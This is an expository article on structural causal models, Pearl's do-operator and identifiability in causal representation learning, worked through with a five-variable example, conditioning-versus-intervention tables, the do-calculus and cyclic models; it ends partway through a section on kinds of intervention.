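# The do-operator and structural causal models as the basis for interventional data in representation learning

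## Causal models, hidden factors and why passive data are not enough

A structural causal model is a set of equations that describes how each variable in a system gets its value from the variables that cause it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the framework in the 1990s, along with a notation, the do-operator, for the effects of an intervention, which sets a variable from outside the system. Representation learning is the part of machine learning that searches raw data for the few quantities that underlie them, such as the positions of the objects in a photograph, given only its pixels. Causal representation learning combines the two. Its main question is when data collected under interventions reveal hidden quantities that passive observation alone would not.

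### Equations with a direction

A structural causal model (SCM) contains one equation for each variable,

Z_i = f_i(PA_i, N_i),

where PA_i stands for the direct causes of Z_i, and N_i is a noise term, a random quantity that covers every influence the modeller leaves unexplained. A probability distribution over the noise terms completes the model. The equation for Z_i is its mechanism. The same word also covers the conditional distribution of Z_i given its direct causes, which the equation implies.

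The equals sign in a structural equation works like an assignment in a computer program, with the right-hand side producing the left. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) gives the example of a symptom whose severity is a multiple of the severity of a disease, plus noise. Algebra lets us solve the equation for the disease, but the rearranged version would wrongly suggest that the symptom causes the disease. In the 1920s the geneticist Sewall Wright drew arrows from causes to their effects alongside the equations to prevent this misreading, and the graph of an SCM still works this way. A variable's parents are its direct causes, its children are its direct effects, and its descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following arrows forward. The standard theory assumes that no path of arrows leads back to its starting point.

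Most of the assumptions in a causal graph are expressed by its missing arrows. As Pearl points out, leaving out an arrow assumes that there is no direct influence at all. This is a much stronger assumption than including one, which only allows for an influence whose size must still be estimated and may be small.

Take a system of five variables whose noise terms N1 to N5 are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1:

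| Variable | Equation | Parents | Children | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z1 | Z1 = N1 | none | Z2, Z5 | 1 |
| Z2 | Z2 = 2·Z1 + N2 | Z1 | Z3 | 5 |
| Z3 | Z3 = Z2 + N3 | Z2 | Z4 | 6 |
| Z4 | Z4 = −Z3 + N4 | Z3 | none | 7 |
| Z5 | Z5 = Z1 + N5 | Z1 | none | 2 |

The graph is a chain of arrows from Z1 to Z2 to Z3 to Z4, with another arrow from Z1 to Z5. The other four variables are all descendants of Z1, while Z2 has only Z3 and Z4 as descendants. The variances follow from two rules: variances of independent quantities add, and multiplying a quantity by 2 multiplies its variance by 4. So Z2 has variance 4·1 + 1 = 5. Z3 and Z4 each add noise with variance 1, which gives them variances of 6 and 7, since the minus sign in Z4 does not affect the variance.

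Drawing the five noise terms at random and working down the equations produces one sample. The distribution of such samples, from the model as it stands, is the observational distribution. Because the noise terms are independent, it splits into one conditional distribution per variable:

p(z1, …, z5) = p(z1) · p(z2 | z1) · p(z3 | z2) · p(z4 | z3) · p(z5 | z1).

Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* that assuming independent noise amounts to assuming that no two variables share a hidden cause. Variables can still be correlated through a common cause inside the model. Z2 and Z5 have a correlation of 0.63, although no arrow joins them, because Z1 affects both.

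The observational distribution does not determine the arrows. Suppose the noise is normal, and consider Z1 and Z5 alone. In a rival model Z5 comes first, with variance 2, and Z1 = ½·Z5 + N′, where N′ is independent normal noise with variance ½. The two models give the same joint distribution, so no number of samples will separate them. Setting Z5 by hand does separate them, because it shifts Z1 in the rival model but not in the original. Pearl makes the general point that the laws of probability do not determine how a distribution changes when outside conditions change, and that this information has to come from causal assumptions.

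### Factors that nobody recorded

The five variables in the table above are given, but raw data seldom come in that form. A camera records pixels, and Moran and Aragam (2025) note in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* that intervening on a single pixel is generally not meaningful. The quantities with causes and effects are things like an object's position or colour. The paper's other example is gene expression, where a data table may list thousands of genes, but the more useful variables are biological processes that each raise or lower the expression of many genes together.

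In the usual model, a set of latent factors z = (z1, …, zd) takes some value, and a fixed function g, called the mixing function, turns the factors into the recorded data, x = g(z). Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, use the example of pictures of two balls. Here z consists of four numbers, two coordinates for each ball, x is the image, and g is the rendering software. They require g to be injective, which means that two different arrangements of the balls never give the same picture, because otherwise x would not always determine z.

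A learning system has access to x but not to z or g. The common approach is to train two functions together. An encoder f maps each data point to a short list of numbers, ẑ = f(x), and a decoder h maps those numbers back to a data point. Training reduces the reconstruction loss, such as the average squared difference between x and h(f(x)). If the loss reaches zero, ẑ contains everything needed to rebuild x. Other training tasks include predicting a hidden part of an image from the visible part. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) found on an image benchmark that the choice of task strongly affects how well a causal constraint on the factors works.

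Perfect reconstruction does not guarantee that ẑ corresponds to the individual factors. Ahuja and colleagues point out that, for any encoder and decoder that reconstruct perfectly, we can apply any invertible map b from lists of d numbers to lists of d numbers after the encoder and undo it before the decoder. The reconstruction is still perfect. In the picture of the two balls, b could replace two horizontal positions with their sum and difference, or do something far more complicated, and the loss would still be zero.

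### What it means to recover a factor

The missing property is called identifiability. A model is identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of data. In symbols, if P_θ1 = P_θ2 then θ1 = θ2. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain this with a coin. If the parameter is the probability of heads, enough tosses will determine it. But if the "coin" is a program that draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints heads when the number is zero or more, the probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4 give the same probability of heads. The problem is in the model, so neither more tosses nor a better estimation method can fix it.

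The strict definition of identifiability is too demanding for hidden factors. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) describes exact recovery as typically unattainable, so researchers instead prove identifiability up to a stated ambiguity. The mildest ambiguity is the order of the factors. Nothing in an image marks one factor as the first, so a method that returns the right factors in a different order has lost no information. The next mildest is scale. If a factor is multiplied by 3, the mixing function can divide it by 3 again, which amounts to measuring a position in different units. Some results also leave the zero point undetermined.

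When the mixing function may be nonlinear, an elementwise reparametrisation usually remains as well. Each estimated factor is then an invertible function of a single true factor, ẑ_j = ψ_j(z_π(j)), where π is a permutation. For example, an estimate could equal the cube of a ball's horizontal position, which stretches the scale unevenly but depends on no other factor. Identifiability up to blocks is weaker. The method separates groups of factors but may mix the factors within each group, so one ball's two coordinates may be mixed with each other but not with the other ball's. Li and colleagues say this weaker goal is often more realistic. Unlike an arbitrary invertible map b, all four ambiguities keep unrelated factors separate.

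### The rotated pair

One might hope to exclude the arbitrary maps by asking for more than reconstruction. Suppose an engineer knows that there are two true factors, that they are independent, and that each follows the standard normal distribution, and accepts only an encoder whose outputs have those properties. Rotate the true factors by 45 degrees:

u1 = (z1 − z2)/√2,  u2 = (z1 + z2)/√2.

Both u1 and u2 have mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is (Var z1 − Var z2)/2 = 0. They are jointly normal because they are linear combinations of independent normal variables, so zero covariance means they are independent. The pair (u1, u2) therefore has the same distribution as (z1, z2). Geometrically, the joint density depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation does not change.

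The rotated pair can have its own mixing function, which undoes the rotation and then applies g. Every image then appears with the same probability as before, so both pairs pass the engineer's test and any other test that uses only passive samples of x, however many there are.

The two descriptions differ greatly in practice. Let z1 be an object's horizontal position and z2 its brightness. Raising u1 by one unit while holding u2 fixed moves the object 0.71 units to the right and lowers its brightness by 0.71. Someone who reads u1 as "position" will be wrong about what the model does when u1 changes.

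The difficulty of identifying hidden factors from data predates deep learning. Factor analysis is a statistical method that models each recorded feature as a weighted sum of hidden factors plus noise. If the factors are normally distributed, any rotation of them gives weights that fit the data equally well. Moran and Aragam present the modern problem as a descendant of this one. Many deep models have the same problem. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that variational autoencoders, which are widely used generative networks with an encoder and a decoder, tend to assume independent normal factors, which the data cannot distinguish from rotated ones.

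### The general impossibility results

The rotation trick depends on the normal distribution, but assuming a different distribution does not help if the mixing function is unrestricted. Nonlinear independent component analysis is the task of recovering independent factors from a nonlinear mixture. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that this task always has infinitely many solutions if the space of mixing functions is unrestricted.

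The construction builds on an idea from Georges Darmois in 1952, which Hyvärinen and colleagues describe for two recorded variables, x1 and x2. It replaces each data point's x2 with its rank among all points with the same x1, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1. These ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every value of x1, so the rank is independent of x1. The data can therefore be explained by two independent factors, x1 and the rank, even though x1 is just a recorded variable. The same steps work after any initial transformation of x1 and x2, so practically anything can pass for an independent factor. Each factor can then easily be stretched to match the distribution of a true one.

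*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a version of this result for machine learning, where "disentangled" means that a change in one true factor changes one learned factor. For any two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density, infinitely many invertible maps preserve that distribution while making every new factor depend on every old one, almost everywhere. The proof uses the same rotation. It converts each factor to a uniform variable with the factor's own cumulative distribution function, converts that to a standard normal variable, rotates the whole set so that every coordinate mixes with every other, and reverses the two conversions. This works even for uniform factors, whose distribution is not rotationally symmetric.

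They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. Random seeds and tuning settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without the true factor values. The theorem rules out success only when the data lacks structure that a suitable method can use, and real data may have such structure. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) cite both impossibility results when discussing tools that extract readable features from the internal activity of language models. They argue that readable features do not by themselves show that the extracted set is the only one possible.

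The problem is, if anything, worse when the hidden factors cause one another. Let the five variables of the earlier table be hidden, and let x = g(Z1, …, Z5). Substituting the equations into g gives x as a function of N1, …, N5. This describes the same data equally accurately, with five independent factors and no arrows between them. Passive data therefore can't show whether the hidden factors are causally related at all. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, observe that when an ordinary autoencoder learns from such data, the causal graph becomes an implicit part of the decoder.

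### Stronger assumptions or richer data

Moran and Aragam write that such models can be made identifiable by restricting their form or by obtaining richer data from different environments. An environment is a dataset drawn under one fixed condition.

The best-known restriction assumes linear mixing of independent factors that are not normally distributed. For example, two independent uniform factors fill a square centered at zero. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, where an extreme value of one coordinate forces the other to be zero, so the rotated coordinates are dependent. Linear independent component analysis uses this difference to recover the factors up to order and scale. Another option is to assume that each factor has at least two recorded features that depend on it alone. Both approaches work when their assumptions are true, but these assumptions usually concern things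 nobody has observed. Independence is a particularly awkward assumption in a causal setting. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of forks and knives, which tend to appear together but which we would still want to represent as separate objects.

Richer data can also make the factors identifiable. In the example with two normal factors, suppose we add a second environment in which z1 has variance 4 and z2 still has variance 1. The true factors remain independent, but the rotated pair now has covariance (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Since u1 and u2 each have variance 2.5, their correlation is 0.6. Requiring independence in both environments therefore rules out the 45-degree rotation, along with every other rotation except those that only swap factors or flip signs. A general nonlinear mixing function requires more variation. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs for time series in which the distributions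 of the factors change from one segment to the next. Each segment adds its own independence requirements, and with enough of them, plus some technical conditions, the factors become identifiable up to a function of each one separately.

### Letting the factors follow a causal model

Most of this work assumed the factors were independent, or independent given some recorded side information. In 2021 Schölkopf and colleagues set out a different programme, causal representation learning. In it, the hidden factors themselves follow an SCM, the data are a nonlinear function of those factors, and the learner has to find the factors and their mechanisms together.

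An assumption about how the world changes makes this more than a change of vocabulary. Under this assumption, which they call the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, small changes in a distribution tend to come from changes in a few mechanisms, while the rest stay as they were. Their example uses weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both. If the joint distribution is split into altitude and temperature given altitude, only the altitude part needs replacing when moving from one country to the other, whereas both parts change if it is split into temperature and altitude given temperature.

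In the five-variable system, changing the equation for Z3 replaces only the term p(z3 | z2). The values of Z4 also shift because they depend on Z3, but the rule that produces them stays the same. In scrambled coordinates, many terms generally change at once. Pixels are an extreme case. When a finger moves and knocks over a cube, many pixels change, although the outside action directly changed only the finger's position. A learner can therefore prefer coordinates in which the differences between environments are few and local, so interventions on the factors provide information about what the factors are.

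How much the data reveal about the hidden factors depends on which interventions are available. If two factors always change together, the learner has no basis for separating them. The mixing function must also stay the same. Ahuja and colleagues assume the same g before and after an intervention, so that any difference in the images comes from the factors and not from, say, a new camera. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, an October 2026 review, states more generally that changes across environments can identify a representation if the model limits which parts of the mechanisms and of the measurement may change. The do-intervention, written do(Z = z), meets the condition on mechanisms in the strictest way, since it replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves every other equation unchanged.

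## Performing a do-intervention and seeing what changes

### Deleting an equation

*Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) defines an intervention as an edit to a model's equations. Setting a variable X_i to the value x_i means deleting the equation that normally determines X_i, substituting x_i for X_i in all the other equations, and solving those equations. The noise terms keep their original distribution. The solution gives a new distribution over the remaining variables, which is the effect of the intervention. Setting several variables at once means deleting one equation for each. Pearl mostly wrote this operation as set(X_i = x_i) at the time, and later as do(X_i = x_i).

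The paper opens with a farming example that shows why an intervention removes an equation from the model. Farmers fumigate soil to control eelworms, and a researcher wants to know how much the fumigant changes the oat yield. The farmers insist on deciding for themselves which plots to treat, and their choice depends on last year's eelworm population. In the model, the equation for fumigation describes this choice. To work out what would happen if every plot got the same dose, the researcher deletes that equation and keeps the rest, because the farmers would no longer be choosing but the worms, birds and oats would behave as they did before.

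A do-intervention removes every arrow into the target variable from the causal graph and keeps every arrow out of it, so the target no longer depends on its former causes but still affects the variables downstream.

The idea behind the do-operator predates its notation. Pearl traces it to econometrics, including work by Trygve Haavelmo in 1943, and credits Robert Strotz and Herman Wold with the first explicit proposal, in 1960, to "wipe out" equations. James Robins had a related formula in 1986, and Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines worked out the graphical version in 1993. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) quotes Pearl's recollection of a lecture that Spirtes gave in Uppsala in 1991. One slide showed how a causal diagram changes when someone manipulates a variable, and Pearl called it the key to his own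 account. In *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, Pearl (2014) wrote that the whole framework evolved from Haavelmo's insight.

### Setting Z2 to 3

Take the five-variable system from the previous section and suppose that all its noise terms are normal. Write N(m, v) for a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The intervention do(Z2 = 3) deletes the equation Z2 = 2·Z1 + N2 and puts 3 wherever Z2 appeared, which was only in the equation for Z3:

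Z1 = N1

Z3 = 3 + N3

Z4 = −Z3 + N4

Z5 = Z1 + N5

Z1 is still N(0, 1) and Z5 is still N(0, 2), since nothing in their equations has changed. Z3 is now 3 plus a noise term with variance 1, so it follows N(3, 1). Substituting this into the equation for Z4 gives Z4 = −3 − N3 + N4, which follows N(−3, 2).

Intervening in a program that simulates the system requires changing only one line. Suppose the program draws the noise values 1, −0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and −1. The original equations give Z1 = 1, Z2 = 1.5, Z3 = 1.7, Z4 = −1.3 and Z5 = 0. If the line for Z2 is changed to set Z2 to 3, the same draws give Z1 = 1, Z2 = 3, Z3 = 3.2, Z4 = −2.8 and Z5 = 0.

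### Seeing that Z2 is 3

Someone who cannot intervene might try to get the same information by collecting many passive samples and keeping those in which Z2 happens to be very close to 3. Statisticians call this conditioning. It differs from intervening because when we condition, "we change nothing; we merely narrow our focus" (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016, *The Effects of Interventions*).

When we keep only the samples with Z2 = 3, we learn something about the causes of Z2. Since Z2 = 2·Z1 + N2, a high value of Z2 is partly due to a high value of Z1. The covariance of Z1 and Z2 is 2 and the variance of Z2 is 5, so the expected value of Z1 rises by 2/5 for each unit of Z2. In these samples, Z1 therefore has mean 1.2, and its variance falls to 1 − 2²/5 = 0.2. Z5 equals Z1 plus its own noise, so it has mean 1.2 and variance 1.2.

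| Quantity | Observational | Conditioned on Z2 = 3 | After do(Z2 = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z1 | N(0, 1) | N(1.2, 0.2) | N(0, 1) |
| Z2 | N(0, 5) | 3 | 3 |
| Z3 | N(0, 6) | N(3, 1) | N(3, 1) |
| Z4 | N(0, 7) | N(−3, 2) | N(−3, 2) |
| Z5 | N(0, 2) | N(1.2, 1.2) | N(0, 2) |
| Covariance of Z1 and Z5 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Covariance of Z1 and Z3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Covariance of Z3 and Z4 | −6 | −1 | −1 |

The last two columns match for Z3 and Z4 only because Z1 affects them solely through Z2. If we add a direct arrow from Z1 to Z3, so that Z3 = Z2 + Z1 + N3, they no longer match. Conditioning on Z2 = 3 then gives Z3 a mean of 4.2 and a variance of 1.2, because the selected samples have unusually high values of Z1, while setting Z2 to 3 gives a mean of 3 and a variance of 2.

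The gap can be much bigger than this. Bareinboim and colleagues use a game with two dice in which X is the sum and Y is the difference. If we observe X = 2, both dice must show 1, so Y is certainly 0. If someone instead misreports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the dice are unaffected and the probability that Y = 0 is still 1/6.

They also give a medical example where the two calculations disagree about whether a drug helps. A quarter of the population has a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant people develop a certain symptom, and doctors tend to prescribe the drug to people with that symptom. In this model, a treated patient survives if and only if they are resistant. Of the people who took the drug, 74% are resistant and survive, while 32% of those who did not take it survive. But if everyone had to take the drug, only the resistant 25% would survive, compared with 40%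 if nobody took it. The drug looks good in passive data because doctors give it mostly to people who were going to do well anyway.

### The truncated factorisation

There is a shortcut for finding the new distribution without solving the equations again. As the previous section showed, the observational distribution of the five variables splits into one factor per variable:

p(z1, …, z5) = p(z1) · p(z2 | z1) · p(z3 | z2) · p(z4 | z3) · p(z5 | z1).

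Each factor comes from one equation. Once we fix the parents of Z3, for example, the only randomness left in Z3 comes from N3, and N3 is independent of those parents. So p(z3 | z2) is just the distribution of z2 + N3. The intervention leaves this equation and its noise alone, and the factor therefore stays as it was. The same argument covers Z1, Z4 and Z5. The edited model still has no loops and its noise terms are still independent, so its distribution also splits into one factor per variable. The factor for Z2 is the only one that differs. Z2 now has no parents and takes the value 3 with certainty, which leaves

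p(z1, z3, z4, z5 | do(Z2 = 3)) = p(z1) · p(z3 | Z2 = 3) · p(z4 | z3) · p(z5 | z1).

In general, for a do-intervention that sets Z_i to z*,

p(z1, …, zd | do(Z_i = z*)) = ∏_{j ≠ i} p(z_j | pa_j) if z_i = z*, and 0 otherwise.

This is the truncated factorisation. Pearl notes that it also follows from Robins's formula and from a theorem of Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, who reported that Stephen Fienberg had independently conjectured it in a 1991 seminar. The derivation does not assume a particular form for the equations or a particular distribution for the noise.

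In the formula, conditioning and intervening differ in what we divide the joint distribution by. To condition on Z2 = 3, we divide the joint distribution at Z2 = 3 by p(Z2 = 3), a single number, whereas to intervene we divide it by p(Z2 = 3 | z1), which varies with z1. Dividing by p(Z2 = 3 | z1) reweights the samples that had Z2 = 3. Those with Z1 near 1.5 get the smallest weights, because Z2 = 3 is most likely when Z1 is near 1.5 (2·1.5 = 3). After the reweighting, Z1 is centred on zero again. This works on passive data if we have recorded Z1 and know that it is the only parent of Z2.

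### What changes and what does not

Pearl writes that an intervention "can affect only the descendants" of its target, which include indirect descendants as well as children. Intervening on Z2 changes the distribution of Z4 from N(0, 7) to N(−3, 2), although Z4 is not a child of Z2, because the change in Z3 carries on down the chain. Ahuja and colleagues are therefore wrong in general when they write that a do-intervention affects the distribution of the target's children, while the distribution of the remaining factors "remains unaltered".

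The slip does not affect their theorems. Their formal condition fixes one factor and lets the others follow whatever distribution goes with that intervention, subject to a requirement on the range of values they cover. Even images selected from a passive dataset because they share a background colour can satisfy it, although in the terms used here that is conditioning, not intervening. But the distinction matters to anyone who wants to infer the causal structure from changes in the data.

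An intervention leaves the joint distribution of the target's non-descendants unchanged, not just their marginal distributions, because none of their equations contains the target or any of its descendants. In the example, Z1 and Z5 keep both their marginal distributions and their covariance of 1. Conditioning can change the joint distribution, and in the table it reduces that covariance to 0.2.

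Intervening on a variable does not always change the distributions of its descendants, and it may change only some of their properties. If we set Z2 to 0 instead of 3, the mean of Z3 stays at zero and only its variance falls, from 6 to 1. Now suppose that Z4 had a second arrow from Z2, with Z4 = Z2 − Z3 + N4. Since Z3 = Z2 + N3, the contributions of Z2 cancel, leaving Z4 = −N3 + N4. No intervention on Z2 would then change the distribution of Z4, even though Z4 is a descendant of Z2.

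An intervention can change the relation between a non-descendant and a descendant of the intervened variable without changing the non-descendant itself. Before the intervention, Z1 and Z3 have a covariance of 2 and a correlation of 0.82. Afterwards both are zero, because Z1 affected Z3 only through the equation for Z2, which the intervention deleted. A regression of Z3 on Z1 fitted to the observational data has a slope of 2, but it no longer helps predict Z3 under do(Z2 = 3), even though the distribution of Z1 is unchanged.

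The intervention changes only the target's mechanism. Every other mechanism stays the same, including those of the target's children. Z3 and Z4 have new distributions, and their covariance has gone from −6 to −1, but Z3 still equals Z2 plus noise with variance 1, and Z4 still equals −Z3 plus noise with variance 1.

Comparing conditional distributions across the two datasets shows that only the rule for Z2 differs. The distribution p(z4 | z3) is the same in both, and p(z3 | z2) is the same at the one value of Z2 where the comparison is possible. An analyst who compares the datasets one variable at a time will find that Z2, Z3 and Z4 have all changed, and could easily conclude that someone had intervened on all three. Comparing conditional distributions requires the variables themselves, which a learner that sees only images must find first.

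### The same data with different answers

Calculating the effect of do(Z2 = 3) required the equations because the observational distribution alone does not determine it. The previous section reversed the arrow between Z1 and Z5 without changing their joint distribution, and we can do the same for Z1 and Z2. In the reversed model, Z2 has distribution N(0, 5) and Z1 = 0.4·Z2 + N′, where N′ is independent normal noise with variance 0.2. The other three equations are unchanged, and so is the joint distribution of all five variables.

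We now set Z2 to 3 in the rival model. Z2 has no parents there, so the intervention cuts no arrows and Z2 still affects Z1. Z1 becomes 1.2 + N′, which is N(1.2, 0.2), and Z5 becomes N(1.2, 1.2). These are the entries in the middle column of the table. In the first model they result only from selecting cases where Z2 is 3, but in the rival model the intervention causes them. The two models therefore have the same observational distribution but different interventional distributions.

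Bareinboim and colleagues show that this is typical and not specific to normal distributions. They prove that, for models whose variables take finitely many values, the observational distribution almost always does not determine the answers to some questions about interventions. "Almost always" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero among all such models. The theorem concerns observational data with no further assumptions. A known graph or restrictions on the form of the equations can settle many of these questions, but the analyst has to supply that information or collect data under an intervention.

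### Changing one mechanism at a time

All these calculations assume that we can replace one equation without disturbing the others. Pearl calls equations with this property autonomous, and credits the idea to 1953 work by the economists Herbert Simon and Tjalling Koopmans. More recent work on machine learning often uses the term "independent mechanisms".

Independence of mechanisms differs from independence of the noise terms. The noise terms are independent if, within the observational data, the value of N1 carries no information about the value of N2. The mechanisms are independent if the rule for one variable can change while the rules for the others stay the same. The rival model has independent noise terms but not independent mechanisms.

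Suppose the original model is true and the variance of N1 rises from 1 to 4. In the original model, only the distribution of Z1 changes, and the equation Z2 = 2·Z1 + N2 still holds. Describing the same data with the rival model requires revising two mechanisms. The variance of Z2 rises from 5 to 17, and in the equation for Z1, the coefficient rises from 0.4 to 8/17 (about 0.47) and the variance of N′ rises from 0.2 to about 0.24. The rival model still fits each dataset with independent noise, but its mechanisms change together. Schölkopf and colleagues rely on this pattern when they expect a change in the world to affect only a few mechanisms of the correct model.

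A do-intervention requires the strongest form of autonomy, because it assumes that one mechanism can be removed entirely without changing the others. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell note that the usual calculation tacitly assumes the action has no side effects. In their example, a patient is forced to take a drug despite his religious objections, and being forced might affect his recovery in a way that the drug does not. In that case the action has changed more than the equation for drug use, and the model needs an explicit term for the extra effect. We cannot determine from the algebra alone whether a real action matches the edit in the model.

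Autonomy also gives a coefficient its causal meaning. Suppose that Z1 is unrecorded and an analyst regresses Z5 on Z2. The slope is 2/5, so a one-unit difference in Z2 goes with a predicted difference of 0.4 in Z5. This correctly describes the observational data but not the effect on Z5 of setting Z2, which is zero. By contrast, the coefficient of 1 on Z2 in the equation for Z3 is the amount by which Z3 rises when someone raises Z2 by one unit, regardless of how Z2 got its value. Pearl stresses that this holds even if the noise terms are correlated. The correlation would make the coefficient harder to estimate from passive data but would not change its meaning.

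### The do-operator and the do-calculus

The do-operator defines the effect of an intervention. The do-calculus, also from Pearl's 1995 paper, is a set of three rules for working out that effect from passive data when the graph is known but the equations are not. Representation learning uses the do-calculus much less than the do-operator.

In the simplest case we can do without the rules. If someone has recorded all the parents of the target, the truncated factorisation already gives the answer. For a drug X, a recovery Y and a single parent Z of the drug variable, it reduces to

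p(y | do(x)) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) · p(z).

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell apply this to 700 patients, where Z is sex. Among the men, 93% recovered with the drug and 87% without it. Among the women, 73% recovered with the drug and 69% without it. Weighting each sex by its share of the patients gives a recovery rate of 83.2% if everybody takes the drug and 78.2% if nobody does. In the pooled data, the recovery rate is lower with the drug than without it, because most of the people who took the drug were women, who recovered less often with or without it.

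This calculation is correct only if the graph is correct. If Z were blood pressure at the end of the study, and the drug affected it, Z would be a child of X, not a parent. We would then need a different formula for the same numbers, one that does not average over Z. The pooled comparison would be correct in showing that the drug is harmful.

When some parents are unrecorded, the rules come in. They depend on a graphical test called d-separation. Consider a path between two variables that may follow arrows in either direction. A set of variables S blocks the path if a member of S lies on it at a point where two arrowheads do not meet. S also blocks the path if two arrowheads do meet at some variable C, and neither C nor any descendant of C is in S. If S blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given S. Each rule applies this test to a graph from which we have removed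 certain arrows, and the five-variable system illustrates all of them:

- Rule 1 permits us to drop an observation. p(z3 | do(z2), z1) = p(z3 | do(z2)), because no path connects Z1 and Z3 once we remove the arrows into Z2.
- Rule 2 permits us to exchange setting for seeing. p(z3 | do(z2)) = p(z3 | z2), because no path connects Z2 and Z3 once we remove the arrows out of Z2. This is why the last two columns of the table agree about Z3.
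- Rule 3 permits us to drop an intervention. p(z5 | do(z2)) = p(z5), because no path connects Z2 and Z5 once we remove the arrows into Z2.

If a chain of such steps removes every "do" from an expression, the result is an ordinary probability that we can estimate from passive data. Pearl's best-known example concerns smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer, with an unrecorded gene that might encourage smoking and also cause cancer. We can't adjust for the gene, but if smoking causes cancer only through tar, and the gene does not affect tar directly, the rules give the effect in two stages. We can estimate the effect of smoking on tar directly from the data, and the effect of tar on cancer by adjusting for smoking. In other graphs no derivation exists. The simplest has an arrow from X to Y and an unrecorded common cause of both, which could account for any part of the association between them.

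In 1995 Pearl left open whether the three rules were enough to derive every effect that the graph and passive data determine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The do-calculus*, Huang and Valtorta proved in 2006 that they are, as did Shpitser and Pearl independently that same year.

The do-calculus requires a graph of named variables and measurements of at least some of them. A learner that starts from pixels has neither, so it cannot apply the calculus to hidden factors it has not yet found. It can still learn from data collected under do-interventions. This requires the do-operator, which describes how those data were generated, but not the do-calculus.

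### When the variables form a loop

So far we have assumed a graph without loops. In such a graph we can solve the equations in order, from causes to effects, so each draw of the noise gives exactly one solution. A do-intervention only removes arrows, so it can't create a loop, and the edited model also has exactly one solution for each draw.

Some systems do have loops, at least when we describe their state at equilibrium. Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, give the example of a market where price depends on the quantities supplied and demanded, which in turn depend on price. Pearl's definition of an intervention still makes sense, because we can delete an equation and substitute a value. The difficulty is solving the equations that remain.

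Even without an intervention, a model with a loop may have too many solutions or none. Bongers and colleagues give two-variable examples of both. If X1 = X2 and X2 = X1, any two equal values are a solution, so the model does not determine a distribution. If X1 = X2 + 1 and X2 = X1, there is no solution.

An intervention can also break a model that was in good order. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, consider

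X1 = X2 + E1

X2 = X1 + X3 + E2

X3 = −X1 + E3

where the E terms are independent standard normal noise. Putting the third equation into the second cancels X1 and leaves X2 = E2 + E3. The other two variables follow at once, so there is exactly one solution. Now apply do(X3 = 1). The second equation becomes X2 = X1 + 1 + E2, and combining it with the first gives X1 = X1 + 1 + E1 + E2. This holds only if E1 + E2 is exactly −1, which has probability zero. The original system had a solution only because X3 offset the influence of X1 on X2, and the intervention removed the offset. If we also set X2 to 1, the remaining loop is broken and the model has a solution again, with X1 = 1 + E1.

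In a model like this, "the distribution after do(X3 = 1)" is undefined. One remedy is to use only what the 2021 paper calls simple models, in which every subset of the equations has a unique solution given the values of the other variables and the noise. All loop-free models are simple, and so are some with loops. Setting variables in a simple model always produces another simple model, so every do-intervention has a well-defined result.

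Researchers who learn from cyclic data usually have to assume a condition of this kind. In *SCOUT*, Turkoglu, Sethuraman and Fekri (2026) infer causal graphs with loops from experiments that alter mechanisms without cutting variables off from their parents. They treat each sample as a snapshot of a system at equilibrium, and assume that under every intervention they consider, the noise uniquely determines the variables and the variables determine the noise. To ensure this in practice, they force the functions in their neural networks to be contractive, which means that any two outputs are closer together than their inputs by at least a fixed proportion. Applying a contractive function repeatedly leads from any starting point to the same fixed point, which is the equilibrium. This requirement excludes systems with stronger feedback, including some that do settle down.

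## Choosing the kind of intervention

A do-intervention holds its target at one value, which is often impossible in practice. *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2020) uses smoking as an example. Setting smoking to zero would mean a society without cigarettes, which no government is likely to achieve. A government could, however, raise taxes and tighten age limits, and perhaps cut smoking among people under 21 by 90%. Whether a young person smokes would still depend on factors such as peer pressure, but the probability of smoking given those factors would be a tenth of what it was.

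Someone planning an experiment has to decide how far to override the target variable's equation, how many variables to target, how much to find out about which ones changed, and whether to observe the same case with and without the intervention.

### Replacing, weakening or shifting a mechanism

Take the five-variable system again, with normal noise and Z2 as the target. Without an intervention, Z2 = 2·Z1 + N2.

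A perfect intervention on Z2 removes its dependence on Z1. Z2 can then take a fixed value, as in a do-intervention, or a random value drawn independently of Z1. If we draw Z2 from N(0, 1), then Z3 has variance 1 + 1 = 2, and the covariance of Z1 and Z2 is zero.

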